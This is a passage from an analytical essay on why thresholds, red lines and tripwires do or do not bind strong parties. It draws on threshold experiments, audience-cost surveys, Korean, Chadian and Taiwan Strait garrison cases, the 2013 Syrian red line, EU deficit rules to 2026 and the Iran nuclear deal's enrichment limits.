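Students who did not know the threshold could still name a target, and about a third proposed 200, the total that would have made the group safe. The target had little effect because a group that stopped just short of it, at 199, faced only a 1 per cent risk. Barrett and Dannenberg see the same pattern in climate negotiations. The 2009 Copenhagen Accord named a 2°C limit on warming but relied on voluntary pledges that were almost certain to miss it. A developer that names a capability threshold may be in a similar position if nobody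 knows what level of ability makes serious harm likely. Each small step beyond the named level would then add only a little risk, so the developer would have little reason to stop there unless someone attached a penalty to crossing it.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) predicted that cooperation would succeed if uncertainty about the threshold was below a certain level and fail if it was above. The payoffs of the 2012 experiment show where such a dividing line comes from. If the possible thresholds cover a range of w chips, an extra chip saves the student who pays for it an average of 15/w euros, plus €0.05, so it is worth €1 to her only if w is below about 15.8. A range from 143 to 157 would have met that condition, but the actual range was 100 chips wide. When Barrett and Dannenberg tested their prediction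 in the laboratory, they found that behaviour was highly sensitive to uncertainty near the dividing line. Better measurement of a threshold might therefore have no effect until the uncertainty nears that line, and then quite suddenly make an agreement possible.

An uncertain threshold may still be better than none. A later article, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, reviews several experiments in which groups coordinated well around a known threshold but failed to coordinate around an uncertain one. It adds that groups facing an uncertain threshold cooperated more than groups facing none. Barrett and Dannenberg's students also gave more than the theory predicted, which was that purely selfish players would contribute nothing.

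All ten members of a group stood to lose the same amount. Suppose one of them had been rich or well protected enough to lose only €4. Even with a known threshold, she would have done better to hold back her five expensive chips, because that would have saved her €4.75. The other nine each had chips to spare and could have made up the difference, but they would then have paid for her safety as well as their own. A threshold may therefore fail to bind the member who can best survive crossing it, even if it would bind a group whose members all had the same amount to lose.

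### Whether the public punishes a broken word

Political scientists study audience costs with survey experiments. They randomly assign each respondent one version of a story, then ask for the respondent's opinion of the leader in it.

Michael Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, asked American adults about a president's response to one country's invasion of another. In one version, the president stayed out from the beginning. In another, he threatened to use force against the invader and then did nothing. He didn't use force in either version, so any difference in approval had to come from the threat. More people disapproved of the president when he made a threat and backed down. This held in a wide range of circumstances, and disapproval grew the further he had escalated before backing down. Some respondents may have disliked the threat itself, though, which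 would make the penalty for not carrying it out look larger than it was.

Leaders seldom admit that they have simply broken their word. In *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012), Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found that a president who backed down lost considerably less support when he explained that new information had changed his mind. The public may be right to forgive him, since people don't want a president to fight a war he has just learned is a mistake. But respondents could not check the information, and a real public often can't either. If the public can't tell a good excuse from a true reason, a leader who controls the information can limit how much support he loses by backing down.

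This is the closest these studies come to testing reinterpretation, but it is still not very close. The president in the story admits that he has changed course, whereas a party that reinterprets its commitment claims to have kept it. A survey also records what people think individually, so it would miss an excuse that works only because each enforcer fears that the others believe it.

These two studies tested threats to fight, but a stronger party more often promises to hold back. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy, Poast and Wallace, 2015) compared the penalties for breaking each kind of commitment. A president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then entered it lost support, but less than one who threatened to intervene and did not. People seem to value consistency in both directions, but the smaller penalty for entering a conflict makes voters a weaker check on a powerful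 state's promise of restraint.

Tripwires are supposed to work on public opinion in another way. If an attacker kills soldiers in a small garrison, the public at home is meant to demand a war it would otherwise have avoided. Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward (2023) tested this in *The Tripwire Effect* by asking Americans about hypothetical attacks on American forces abroad. They found little evidence that the deaths of a small deployed force would sharply raise support for war. That weakens one explanation of how a tripwire works but does not rule out the others. A president might still fight for fear of what allies and rivals would conclude if he did not. Public anger after a real attack could also depend on funerals, television pictures and speeches, which a questionnaire cannot reproduce.

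### Very unequal power

Cason and Mui's players detected every theft, and the two of them could always defeat it together, so the only uncertainty was whether they would respond. In Barrett and Dannenberg's groups, the response was also certain. Tingley's stronger party never had more than a 70 per cent chance of winning, and it paid as much for a fight as the weaker party did. None of these experiments included a bound party that could withstand the enforcers' best response, so they cannot show how such a party would behave.

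The enforcers did not have much to fear either. Cason and Mui's American students typically earned between $25 and $40 for at least 48 rounds, which is less than a dollar a round, and the worst a leader could do was rob them in the next round. People who resist a real government may lose their jobs, freedom or lives, which probably makes bystanders outside the laboratory more cautious. But real victims also have more to gain from resisting, and they may have friends and organisations that strangers in a computer room do not, so we can't be sure that resistance is more common in the laboratory. The experiments are a better guide to what makes resistance more or less likely than to how often it would happen.

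Most of the laboratory subjects were also students. Tingley argues that experienced leaders would probably respond to a longer future in the same direction as students, and perhaps more strongly, since students' behavior moved closer to the theory's predictions with practice. That seems plausible for bargaining but less obvious for resistance, where some bystanders gave up money because they disliked what the leader was doing. A minister or company director who answers to others may be less free to make that sacrifice.

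The laboratory and survey results both show that some people will punish misconduct even when they have little to gain by it. Bystanders occasionally paid to resist even when the experimenters regrouped players at random every round, and survey respondents gave lower ratings to presidents who had broken their word. The results differ on how much a strong party has to fear from such punishment. Survey respondents could disapprove freely and without anyone else's help, whereas resistance in the game cost money and achieved nothing unless the other player joined in. Leaders in most versions of the game went on stealing most of the time.

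Experiments also give a rough measure of how far to trust what people say they would do. In Cason and Mui's experiment, when both players had told each other they would resist, at least one failed to do so in 30 to 52 per cent of cases. They had given their word moments earlier to someone who was relying on it, and only a little money was at stake. A survey respondent who says she would support a war or turn against a president, by contrast, has made no promise and may never have to act on her answer.

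## The historical record of small forces and declared red lines

### Korea and Belgium

In March 1949 Kim Il Sung, the ruler of North Korea, asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. When Stalin asked how many American troops were there, Kim said as many as 20,000, and put the South Korean army at 60,000. Stalin turned him down, partly because the Americans would interfere. By September the North Koreans believed that only 500 to 2,400 Americans remained, and officials in Washington privately described what would be left as a "trip-wire". In April 1950 Stalin approved the invasion. He told Kim that it had to be quick, so that the Americans would have no time to come to their senses.

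Poast and Reiter take this pair of decisions as evidence that a force too small to affect the fighting does little to prevent an attack. When Stalin heard of the first American casualties in 1950, he pressed the North Koreans to conquer the South before reinforcements came. Strategists call this kind of seizure a fait accompli, in which the attacker takes what it wants at once and leaves the other side to accept the loss or fight to reverse it. An attacker that expects to finish quickly may go ahead even if it thinks the state that sent the garrison would like to respond.

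Stalin misjudged how the United States would respond. It sent an army, and the war lasted three years. The small force failed to deter the attack, even though the United States intervened, which is the response a tripwire is supposed to trigger.

A rival explanation is a speech of January 1950, in which Dean Acheson, the American Secretary of State, seemed to leave South Korea outside the area the United States would defend. But Soviet and Chinese officials privately dismissed the speech as a smokescreen, and Stalin still worried about American intervention after hearing about it. Since Stalin's first refusal, the Soviet Union had also tested an atomic bomb, and the Communists had won the civil war in China. The American withdrawal probably mattered, but it is hard to say how much.

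Poast and Reiter's other case is Belgium in 1914, where Britain had no troops. Germany's plan for a two-front war depended on beating France before Russia could mobilise, and the quick way to Paris ran through Belgium. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German General Staff, estimated that attacking France directly would have taken three months longer. He and his colleagues already expected Britain to join the war sooner or later, so a token British force would only have confirmed their expectation. British entry did not trouble them much as long as Britain's army arrived too late.

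A large British army at Liège might have ruined the German timetable. The Belgian chief of staff estimated in 1913 that the fortress city needed 60,000 defenders. It had 25,000 when the Germans attacked, and it fell only two days later than they had planned. It is much more speculative that a British army there would have prevented the whole war. Belgium was neutral and would probably not have let one in, and German leaders who saw it there could have looked for another plan.

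### Whether deaths compel a response

Poast and Reiter also doubt that the deaths of a small garrison would force its government to fight. After American troops died in Lebanon in the early 1980s and in Somalia in the early 1990s, the United States withdrew from both countries. In October 1941 German submarines attacked two American destroyers and killed 126 men. President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation, and naval recruitment fell by 15 per cent. None of these men was guarding the border of a close ally, so the cases are only loosely comparable to Berlin. They are still consistent with the weak effect Musgrave and Ward found in their surveys.

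Even when a public would demand war, an attacker may not expect it to. Japan in 1941, Argentina in 1982 and Iraq in 1990 all wrongly assumed that democracies would accept a loss rather than fight to reverse it. A government that expects an easy victory is tempted to underestimate the chance of a response.

In his 2025 book on tied hands, Reiter argues that protectors don't much want tripwires either. He says that Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy did not send small contingents to Europe to deter the Soviet Union with the prospect of those soldiers' deaths. During the Berlin crises of 1958–59 and 1961, American leaders saw that such deaths might drag them into a war they did not want, and took steps to make the deaths less likely. Reiter thinks states generally behave this way, and remove troops if they fear that losing them would tie their hands.

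Anyone who relies on a protector's garrison faces a serious problem, because the protector is most tempted to weaken the tripwire when an attack seems imminent. An attacker who understands this could stage a crisis and wait for the soldiers to leave. Still, a garrison can deter an attack regardless of why it was sent. The Americans were careful in Berlin, but they stayed, and Soviet leaders could not know how an American president would react to the deaths of several thousand soldiers.

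### When small garrisons have held

*Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (Slack, 2018), a doctoral dissertation by an American air force officer, makes the best case for tripwires. Slack agrees that a small force cannot stop or even slow an attack. But he thinks that openly killing uniformed soldiers stirs up nationalism in their home country, which forces its government to respond. This deters an attacker if the protector also has what he calls the capacity to escalate, meaning it can bring in enough troops afterwards to retake the lost ground.

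This directly answers the argument from the fait accompli. An attacker that overruns a garrison in three days gains little if a much larger army will drive it out a year later. Slack argues that speed matters mainly when the two sides are about equally strong, because the protector must then send reinforcements before the attacker can finish.

To test the idea, Slack examined 36 crises between 1945 and 1986 in which one state threatened another state's ally or dependency. He counted a force as a tripwire if it had at least 300 openly deployed combat troops and the attacker outnumbered it by at least 8 to 1. He considered a protector able to escalate if, adjusting for distance, it was at least twice as powerful as the attacker, or if the two were near parity and the protector had shown it could reinforce quickly.

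Eleven of the crises involved a tripwire. In eight, the protector had the capacity to escalate, and none of those ended in conventional war. In the other three, the protector lacked that capacity. India took Goa from Portugal in 1961, and Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974 despite a Greek contingent there, but the United States did not attack Cuba in 1979, when a small Soviet force was on the island.

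If the two wars had been randomly distributed among the eleven crises, both would have occurred in the three unsupported ones about one time in 18. That is suggestive, though Slack says there are too few cases for statistics. The comparison also leaves out the 25 crises without a tripwire, so it can't show that the soldiers added any deterrence beyond the power of the state that sent them. An attacker who shells an island or arms rebels also counts as deterred here, as long as it does not openly invade and hold territory.

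Slack's case studies are more persuasive than his count. France, Chad's protector, had at least five times Libya's power even after the adjustment for distance. Libya attacked openly in early 1978, then switched to backing Chadian rebels when French troops arrived. After the troops left in 1980, Libya conquered the country in under ten weeks. French troops returned in 1983, left in 1984 and came back in 1986. Libya gave up open conquest each time they came and eventually tried again each time they left. French warnings and France's long history of intervening in the region had not been enough to deter Libya.

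Slack argues that French interests in Chad changed little over those years, while Libya's conduct changed a great deal. This is a reply to the objection that France sent troops when it cared most about Chad, and that Libya was responding to French determination rather than to the soldiers. The deployments also carried a risk that France did not fully control. Chadian forces became strong enough to attack Libyan bases, and Libya then bombed places where it knew there were French troops. It aimed at runways, apparently to limit French deaths.

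In the Taiwan Strait, China timed its attacks around the movements of American ships. During the 1954–55 crisis, it delayed its plans to invade the Dachen Islands while American warships patrolled nearby, and went ahead after they left. In 1958 it shelled supply ships to try to cut off Quemoy, which Chiang Kai-shek had heavily garrisoned. American warships began to escort the convoys but stopped three miles from the shore. Once, the Chinese gunners waited two hours after the supply ships had docked, to be sure that the Americans were not coming closer, before they opened fire on the harbour. When the destroyer *Hopewell* came to help a landing ship, the Chinese torpedo boats broke off their attack and circled it, and neither side fired.

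This is much better evidence than decades of quiet in Berlin. China attacked those ships whenever it could avoid hitting Americans, so the American presence prevented attacks it was otherwise willing to make. American nuclear threats can't explain the pattern, because they did not come and go with the escorts. But the protection extended only as far as the ships did, and China went on shelling Quemoy at a low level until 1979.

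In Cyprus, Turkey was much stronger than Greece, and its forces sought out and attacked the Greek contingent. The Greek government threatened war, mobilised and repeatedly ordered reinforcements to the island, which is roughly what tripwire theory predicts, but it had no means of responding effectively. Its generals thought reinforcement was hopeless against Turkish air and naval power, so they undermined the orders and conspired against the government, which soon fell. Turkey kept the north of the island.

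Slack disagrees with Poast and Reiter partly over definitions. The few hundred Americans left in South Korea in 1950 were largely advisers, and Slack does not count noncombat advisers as a tripwire. This lets him exclude the failure that matters most to Poast and Reiter, who can in turn discount any of his successes that the protector's overall strength would explain. Neither side offers a case in which a small force held off a state that could also have beaten the reinforcements. The Soviet force in Cuba is the closest case, but nothing suggests that the United States was about to invade.

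The Baltic states are the hardest present-day test. A RAND war game published in 2016 found that Russian forces could reach the outskirts of Riga and Tallinn, the capitals of Latvia and Estonia, in about 60 hours. Slack answers that the game ended too early. He put American power at 2.5 times Russia's after adjusting for distance, and all of NATO's at more than five times, enough to retake the territory later. But in each of his three case studies, at most one of the states had nuclear weapons. Russia could seize a city and then threaten to use nuclear weapons against anyone who tried to recover it, and we can't infer from Chad or Cyprus how NATO would respond.

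### Why successes are hard to count

Comparing attacks on places with and without a garrison can mislead, because governments don't place garrisons at random. Suppose a dangerous border has a 40 per cent chance of attack in some decade, which a garrison would cut to 20 per cent, and a quiet border has a 5 per cent chance. If governments send troops to all the dangerous borders and none of the quiet ones, attacks will happen on 20 per cent of the borders with a garrison and 5 per cent of those without. The troops will seem to have made attack four times as likely, even though they halved the risk on the borders where they were stationed.

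The error can also be in the other direction, overstating how much garrisons deter. A government is more willing to station troops where it would fight anyway, so the attacker may have been deterred by a determination it could have seen without the garrison.

Studies of crises also miss the most effective tripwires. A state that finds a commitment entirely convincing makes no threat, so no crisis begins and researchers record no success. The states that make threats already doubt the commitment or badly want what it protects. Slack treats this as an advantage because such states give his theory its hardest test, but he concedes that it is often unclear whether they meant to attack. Historians still argue about whether China intended to invade Quemoy. Slack's eight successes include West Berlin in 1948, which should not count if Poast and Reiter are right about Soviet intentions.

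Statistical studies have mostly found more evidence of deterrence from strong local forces than from token ones. In *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War* (1988), Paul Huth examined 58 attempts by one state to protect another from an imminent attack, of which 34 succeeded. Success was more likely if the protector could deny the attacker a quick and decisive victory. *Understanding the Deterrent Impact of U.S. Overseas Forces* (2020), a larger RAND study, found that heavy American ground forces were associated with less conflict between states, but the evidence that light forces had the same effect was much weaker. In some of its results, light forces were associated with more low-level disputes. This could be because they provoke disputes or because governments send them where disputes are already likely.

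### What allies make of a small garrison

A protector may station troops to reassure its ally as well as to deter an attack. Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg (2018), in *Rethinking Reassurance*, reported conversations with former senior policymakers from the Baltic states. These officials wanted American soldiers at risk, but also weapons that could counter Russian air power. Allies have to worry about whether the protector would come and whether it could win. They may also fear that it will withdraw a small force in a crisis, as Reiter's argument suggests it might.

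The two political scientists tested this more systematically in their 2022 article *Trivial Tripwires?*. According to Mastro, in *Reassurance and Deterrence in Asia*, they compared tripwires with larger fighting forces, temporary demonstrations and forces kept offshore, largely by surveying defence experts in the Baltics and Central Europe. The experts felt safest with large forces based in the country, which show both resolve and capability.

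Mastro doubts that the result applies to Asia. In her view, whether a deployment is a tripwire depends on how much danger the troops are in, whatever their number, and a ship that sails past a disputed island for a day may be in considerable danger. A force's capability also depends on the enemy it faces.

In their earlier piece, Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg proposed armed drones and ships with air defences as an alternative to vulnerable ground troops, because a protector that risks fewer lives has less reason to withdraw. That may well be true, but a protector that loses only a drone also has less reason to go to war, so the weapons would have to deter by what they could do in battle.

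An ally's confidence is weak evidence of how its enemy will act. *Visibility, Vulnerability, and First-Mover Incentives* (2026), a report from the Dutch international affairs institute Clingendael, argues that modern surveillance makes NATO's forward troops in the Baltic states easier to find, so the visible presence that shows political commitment may also encourage Russia to strike first and seize territory quickly. The report recommends keeping some soldiers there but spreading out the other forces and making them harder to detect.

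### Going around the line

States that want territory seldom demand it before seizing it. Altman, in *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017), counted 112 territorial seizures by fait accompli between 1918 and 2016. Only 13 publicly declared threats led a state to hand over territory in that period. Defenders should therefore not expect an ultimatum that gives them time to decide what to do. However, the count covers only successful seizures, so it does not show how many other states were deterred by a red line.

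In *Advancing without Attacking* (2018), Altman studied how states make gains in a crisis when neither side is willing to fire first. They look for moves that the other side's red lines do not cover. A line is easier to get around if it is arbitrary, so that a small step past it hardly seems to matter, or if it is imprecise, incomplete or hard to verify.

His main example is the Berlin blockade. In 1948 the Soviet Union closed the roads, railways and canals into the western sectors. It had not attacked anyone, and the Western powers would have had to shoot first to force a convoy through. They flew the supplies in instead, so the Soviets could stop them only by shooting down aircraft. The Soviets let the planes through and lifted the blockade in May 1949. Neither side crossed the line against attacking, but that line did not prevent the siege of a city, and the weaker garrison withstood the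 siege only because its protectors also found a way to act without crossing the line.

An attacker can also use fighters it does not have to acknowledge. In February 2018, about 500 pro-government fighters, most of them Russian-speaking, attacked a small American outpost in Syria. The Americans had seen them gathering and contacted Russian commanders, who said that no Russians were involved. American air strikes then killed an estimated 200 to 300 of the attackers, and no Americans died. Slack points out that it was still unclear months later who had ordered the attack. Deniability helped both governments avoid a confrontation, but it also weakened the attackers, because Russia could not send aircraft to help fighters whose presence it had denied.

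### The Syrian red line

On 20 August 2012 President Obama told reporters that his view of military action in Syria would change if he saw "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized." The warning was meant to bind the government of Bashar al-Assad, which was fighting a civil war and was far weaker than the United States. It was also meant to bind the United States, because by publicly calling this a red line, Obama staked American credibility, and his own, on responding if Assad crossed it.

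Obama did not say how many chemical weapons counted as "a whole bunch" or how he would respond. By June 2013 his officials had concluded that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons several times on a small scale, killing perhaps 100 to 150 people. The administration said a line had been crossed and promised the opposition more military support, but it did not launch air strikes, and Assad learned that small attacks would not bring them.

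On 21 August 2013 rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit suburbs of Damascus. The American government estimated that 1,429 people died, though other estimates were lower. Obama prepared to strike. On 29 August the British House of Commons voted against taking part, and two days later Obama announced that he would first seek approval from Congress, where he soon seemed likely to lose. On 4 September he told reporters, "I didn't set a red line; the world set a red line", referring to the international ban on chemical weapons. This recast his personal commitment as one shared by Congress and other governments, so they would share the blame if nobody acted on it.

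Russia then took up a remark by John Kerry, the Secretary of State, that Assad could avoid a strike by giving up his chemical weapons. The United States and Russia agreed on a plan on 14 September, and Obama called off the strike. By the following June, Syria had handed over the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals it had declared.

A limited bombing campaign would probably have destroyed far less than that, so the threat probably achieved more than carrying it out would have. But the red line had not prevented the attack, and the threat worked only as pressure on Assad afterward. The disarmament was also incomplete. International investigators found that Syrian forces dropped chlorine on towns in 2014 and 2015 and used sarin again in April 2017, after which President Trump ordered a strike of 59 cruise missiles on a Syrian air base.

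Leon Panetta, Obama's former defence secretary, thought the failure to strike had damaged American credibility, and some critics blamed it for Russia's seizure of Crimea six months later. Obama told *The Atlantic* in 2016 that he was proud of the decision not to strike. He thought proving a willingness to bomb was about the worst reason to use force.

Political scientists disagree about whether backing down makes a state's later threats less credible. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press argued that leaders in a crisis judge a threat by the other side's present power and interests, and pay little attention to whether it kept its word in the past. *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), by Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo, found that states which had backed down were more likely to face later challenges. If Press is right, the American decision not to strike Syria in 2013 isn't needed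 to explain why Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Russia had a large naval base in Crimea, and the United States had never promised to fight for Ukraine.

Huth's results suggest narrower damage. Among his 58 cases, deterrence failed more often when the protector had earlier backed down against the same attacker. On that view, Assad was the person most likely to draw a lesson from September 2013. Within a year his forces were using chlorine, a cruder weapon that was not among the chemicals he had been required to hand over. Investigators did not blame them for another large sarin attack until 2017. He seems to have concluded that some chemical attacks were safe, while remaining wary of repeating the one that had nearly led to American bombing.

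## Numerical limits that strong states left or reread

The European Union's limits on government borrowing and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran both set exact, public numbers, and professional staff measured whether states kept to them. Vagueness therefore cannot explain their failure, though it might explain the failure of Obama's red line, since he never said how many chemical weapons would cross it.

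### Three per cent and sixty per cent

The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 set out the terms on which EU members could adopt a common currency. It limited a government's annual deficit to 3 per cent of GDP and its debt to 60 per cent. The two limits are consistent if the economy grows by 5 per cent a year before adjusting for inflation, because that growth lowers a 60 per cent debt ratio by about 3 points a year, which offsets a 3 per cent deficit. But borrowing does not suddenly become dangerous at 3 per cent. Guy Abeille, a former French budget official, has said that he and a colleague came up with the figure in a hurry in 1981, when their government wanted a ceiling.

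The Stability and Growth Pact of 1997, which Germany had pushed for, added deadlines and fines. Governments that share a currency have reason to care about one another's debts, because one of them may need a rescue. The pact binds the member states, and their own finance ministers, meeting as the Council, enforce it.

The procedure starts when the European Commission, the EU's executive, checks each state's deficit figures. National statisticians compile these figures, and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, reviews them. Under the current test, a state passes if neither last year's deficit nor this year's planned one is above 3 per cent (European Commission, 2026). If either is, the Commission considers whether there is a good excuse. The Council then decides whether the deficit is excessive, sets a deadline, and later judges whether the government has done enough to meet it. A euro member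 that has not done enough may eventually have to pay a fine.

In 2003 the later steps required two thirds of the weighted votes, and the state in question could not vote. Only the twelve euro members, with 70 votes in all, voted on the final warning and the fine. With France excluded, 60 votes remained, so acting against it took 40 votes and blocking action took 21. Germany and Italy together had 20, one too few to block action.

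### How France and Germany escaped

France and Germany both exceeded the 3 per cent deficit limit in 2002 and were heading for about 4 per cent in 2003. The Council had told them to get back under the limit by 2004. The Commission concluded that neither would meet that deadline, offered them another year, and asked the Council to give them formal notice that they must save more, which was the last step before sanctions.

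On 25 November 2003 the ministers declined and instead adopted conclusions that held both procedures "in abeyance" and accepted promises of somewhat smaller savings. Austria, Finland, the Netherlands and Spain voted against, but their combined 20 votes were one too few to block the conclusions.

In Weingast's game, bystanders defend a victim so that others will defend them later. The finance ministers had the opposite incentive. Those who expected to exceed the limit themselves later had reason to be lenient, and all needed French and German support on other matters. The harm from a neighbour's borrowing was also spread across the currency area, so no single country lost much by overlooking it.

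The Commission took the Council to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in July 2004. The Court held that the ministers' failure to reach the required majority was not a decision it could annul. But it did annul their conclusions, because the ministers could not invent a different procedure for France and Germany or rewrite their earlier demands without a new recommendation from the Commission. The Court could not make the ministers enforce the limit, and in December the Commission announced that both countries were on course and needed no further steps. Germany exceeded 3 per cent again in 2005.

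Governments then amended the pact in 2005, keeping both numbers but widening the excuses. Previously, a government was entitled to plead a recession only if output fell by at least 2 per cent in a year. After the reform, any fall qualified, as did a long period of very slow growth. The Commission also had to weigh "other relevant factors", including research spending, pension reform and the costs of European unification, which Germany could use to cover its spending on the former East. The reform lengthened deadlines and let the Council repeat a step instead of moving to the next one. Governments had not needed to amend the debt limit, because the treaty already excused a debt that was falling fast enough. Belgium and Italy had joined the euro with debts of about twice the limit.

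### Making fines automatic

After the euro area's debt crisis, a 2011 reform reversed the vote on fines, so that a fine proposed by the Commission took effect unless a qualified majority of ministers rejected it. Under the voting weights of 2003, France would have needed 40 votes instead of 21 to escape a fine.

The first test came in 2016, when the Council found that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to reduce their deficits. The Commission recommended a fine of zero, and the ministers agreed. A few weeks earlier a journalist had asked Jean-Claude Juncker, the Commission's president, why it had given France extra leeway. "Because it is France," he answered. The reversed vote made it harder for ministers to block a fine, but the Commission still had to propose one.

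The EU has, however, fined governments for misrepresenting their deficit or debt figures. According to Parltrack, a site that tracks European legislation, the 2011 rules allow fines of up to 0.2 per cent of GDP for doing this deliberately or through serious negligence. Spain paid about €19 million in 2015 over the accounts of the Valencia region, and Austria paid about €27 million in 2018 over those of Salzburg. Ministers may have found these penalties easier to accept because the sums were small and regional officials were at fault. It is also harder to blame a false figure on a slow economy.

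The 2024 reform kept the 3 and 60 per cent limits but gave each government its own ceiling on spending growth. The Commission now uses that ceiling to judge whether the government is correcting its deficit. Parltrack's *Excessive deficit procedure* puts the new fine at up to 0.05 per cent of GDP, with another due every six months until the government acts. This is close to Schelling's advice to punish each step modestly. The reform also let the Commission allow for rising interest payments from 2025 to 2027.

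### The limit in late 2026

In November 2026 ten of the EU's 27 members were under a deficit procedure. The Brussels Times' *EU forecasts sharp fiscal challenges by 2027, urges action on skills shortages* lists eight whose procedures the Commission was holding in abeyance: Austria, Belgium, Finland, France, Italy, Poland, Romania and Slovakia. "In abeyance", the phrase from 2003, is now routine and means that the procedure stays open but the Commission sees no need for a further step.

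A government can comply with the spending rules while its deficit grows, as Belgium does. Its ceiling allows spending to rise by 2.5 per cent a year, and the Commission expected a rise of 3.1 per cent in 2027. Belgium still complies because an escape clause lets it exceed the ceiling by up to 0.7 per cent of GDP for defence. Nineteen members have activated the clause, according to Yeni Şafak's *EU warns 11 states on spending rules, seeks escalation for Bulgaria, Hungary* (2026). The Commission also forecast that without new policies, Belgium and France would both have deficits of 5.7 per cent in 2028, the highest in the euro area, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission sets up debt-and-deficit talks with Belgium for next Spring* (2026). Germany and Lithuania were also above 3 per cent, but the Commission decided not to open procedures against them for the time being.

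Only Bulgaria and Hungary faced a tougher response. Hungary does not use the euro, so it risks a suspension of EU funds rather than a fine. Bulgaria had adopted the euro in January. The Council had told it to limit spending growth to 4.2 per cent in 2026, but the Commission calculated that it would reach 10.7 per cent, according to Fakti.bg's *EC requests a sanction of up to €25 million for Bulgaria* (2026). The excess was 2.3 per cent of GDP, and the proposed fine was up to 0.02 per cent of GDP, or about €25 million. The EU had never before fined a member for its deficit, and the finance ministers were due to consider the case on 11 December.

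The excess spending was 115 times the proposed fine. Even at the maximum rate, fines would take 23 years to add up to the same amount. A fine this small can hardly influence a budget much by itself, even though a government has to repay what it borrows and so doesn't gain the full amount it overspends.

The proposed fine did at least embarrass the Bulgarian government. Prime Minister Rumen Radev complained that other countries under the excessive deficit procedure were failing to reduce their deficits, according to The Sofia Globe's *PM Radev says EC’s proposal that Bulgaria be fined over excessive deficit* (2026). Opposition parties said they had warned him. His complaint is partly justified, since Bulgaria's debt was expected to end the year at only 33 per cent of GDP, while France's was well over 100 per cent. But Bulgaria had also overshot its spending ceiling by a wide margin, and the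 Commission judged that France had not, so the case does not settle whether the Commission is harder on small states.

### Whether the limits changed budgets anyway

The 3 per cent limit had its clearest effect before the euro existed, when countries that missed it risked being left out. Italy cut its deficit from about 7 per cent of GDP in 1996 to 2.7 per cent in 1997, partly through a one-off "tax for Europe", some of which it later refunded. Once a country had joined, the others had no procedure for expelling it, so they lost their best leverage.

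If a limit still matters without such leverage, deficits should cluster around it more than they otherwise would, which economists call bunching. Francesca Caselli and Philippe Wingender looked for this in *Bunching at 3 Percent*, a 2018 working paper for the International Monetary Fund. They estimated how EU deficits would have been distributed without the rule and compared this with the deficits that governments reported. The limit appeared to lead to more deficits near 3 per cent and fewer large ones, but also to fewer surpluses.

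So the limit probably restrained some governments even though nobody had paid a fine. It may also have encouraged more careful governments to borrow up to it. Measuring either effect requires an estimate of what governments would have done without the rule, which nobody can observe.

Some of the bunching may also reflect accounting rather than actual budgets. In 1997 France received a payment from France Télécom worth almost half a per cent of GDP, in return for taking on the company's pension obligations. The payment reduced that year's deficit, although the pensions fell due later. Jürgen von Hagen and Guntram Wolff found in a 2006 article that after the pact came in, governments hid part of their borrowing by using transactions that add to debt but not to the reported deficit. Greece admitted in 2004 that its deficit had been above 3 per cent in every year since 1997, including the years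 used to decide whether it could join the euro.

The practice continues. BNT's *Finance Ministry Issues Statement Following EC Recommendation to Fine Bulgaria* (2026) reports that the Bulgarian finance ministry blamed its predecessors for an "artificially adjusted" deficit in 2025 and said Eurostat had confirmed this. The ministry had an obvious interest in blaming them. Still, a government would not disguise its deficit unless it expected to lose something if the true figure came out.

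### Iran's enrichment limits

The nuclear agreement of July 2015 committed Iran to limiting its uranium enrichment, and the United States, the European Union and the UN Security Council to lifting sanctions in return. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power stations usually need 3 to 5 per cent, and bombs about 90 per cent. Most of the enrichment work comes in the early stages, so a country that has reached 60 per cent has done nearly all the work needed to reach 90 per cent.

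Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran could not enrich uranium above 3.67 per cent for fifteen years, or hold more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium hexafluoride (about 203 kilograms of uranium). It could enrich only at Natanz during that time, and could run no more than 5,060 centrifuges there for the first ten years. American officials calculated that Iran would then need about a year to produce enough material for one bomb, compared with two or three months before the agreement. Other governments would therefore have time to respond to a breach.

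Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, could visit Natanz daily. They also monitored uranium mines and centrifuge workshops. If Iran refused them access to a suspicious site, a commission of the parties had to settle the dispute under a fixed 24-day timetable.

### The American exit and the Iranian reply

Iran stayed within the enrichment limits, as the IAEA repeatedly reported. President Trump nevertheless left the agreement in May 2018 and began to restore American sanctions. He complained less about violations than about the limits themselves, which would expire and did not cover Iran's missiles.

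It was easy for Trump to leave the Iran nuclear agreement. President Obama had not submitted it to the Senate as a treaty, and much of the American sanctions relief depended on waivers that lapsed unless the president renewed them every few months. Trump could therefore break the American commitment by not renewing them.

No one could impose much of a penalty on the United States, the strongest party, for leaving the Iran nuclear agreement. Britain, France and Germany opposed the decision and tried to protect their companies' trade with Iran, but most large firms gave up that trade to keep their access to the American market, as if their own governments had left the agreement too. Iran's oil exports fell from roughly 2.5 million barrels a day to less than half a million.

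Iran waited a year and then began to exceed the limits in steps, announcing each one. In July 2019 it passed the 300-kilogram stockpile limit and, a week later, the 3.67 per cent enrichment limit. It reached 20 per cent enrichment in January 2021 and 60 per cent that April. Iranian officials argued that they were still acting within the agreement, because one paragraph let Iran stop performing its commitments if others restored sanctions. On this reading, Iran was enforcing the agreement by punishing the American breach a little at a time, though this did not bring the United States back. The steps also looked very much like salami tactics, and each gave Iran something it might want to keep.

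### A sanction that a veto could not block

Once a participant reported a serious breach, the snapback clause gave the Security Council 30 days to vote to keep UN sanctions lifted. Without that vote, the sanctions would return, and no veto could prevent it.

The United States tried to use the clause in 2020, but its earlier exit from the agreement counted against it. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members rejected the attempt, mostly on the ground that a state that had left the agreement could no longer use its provisions.

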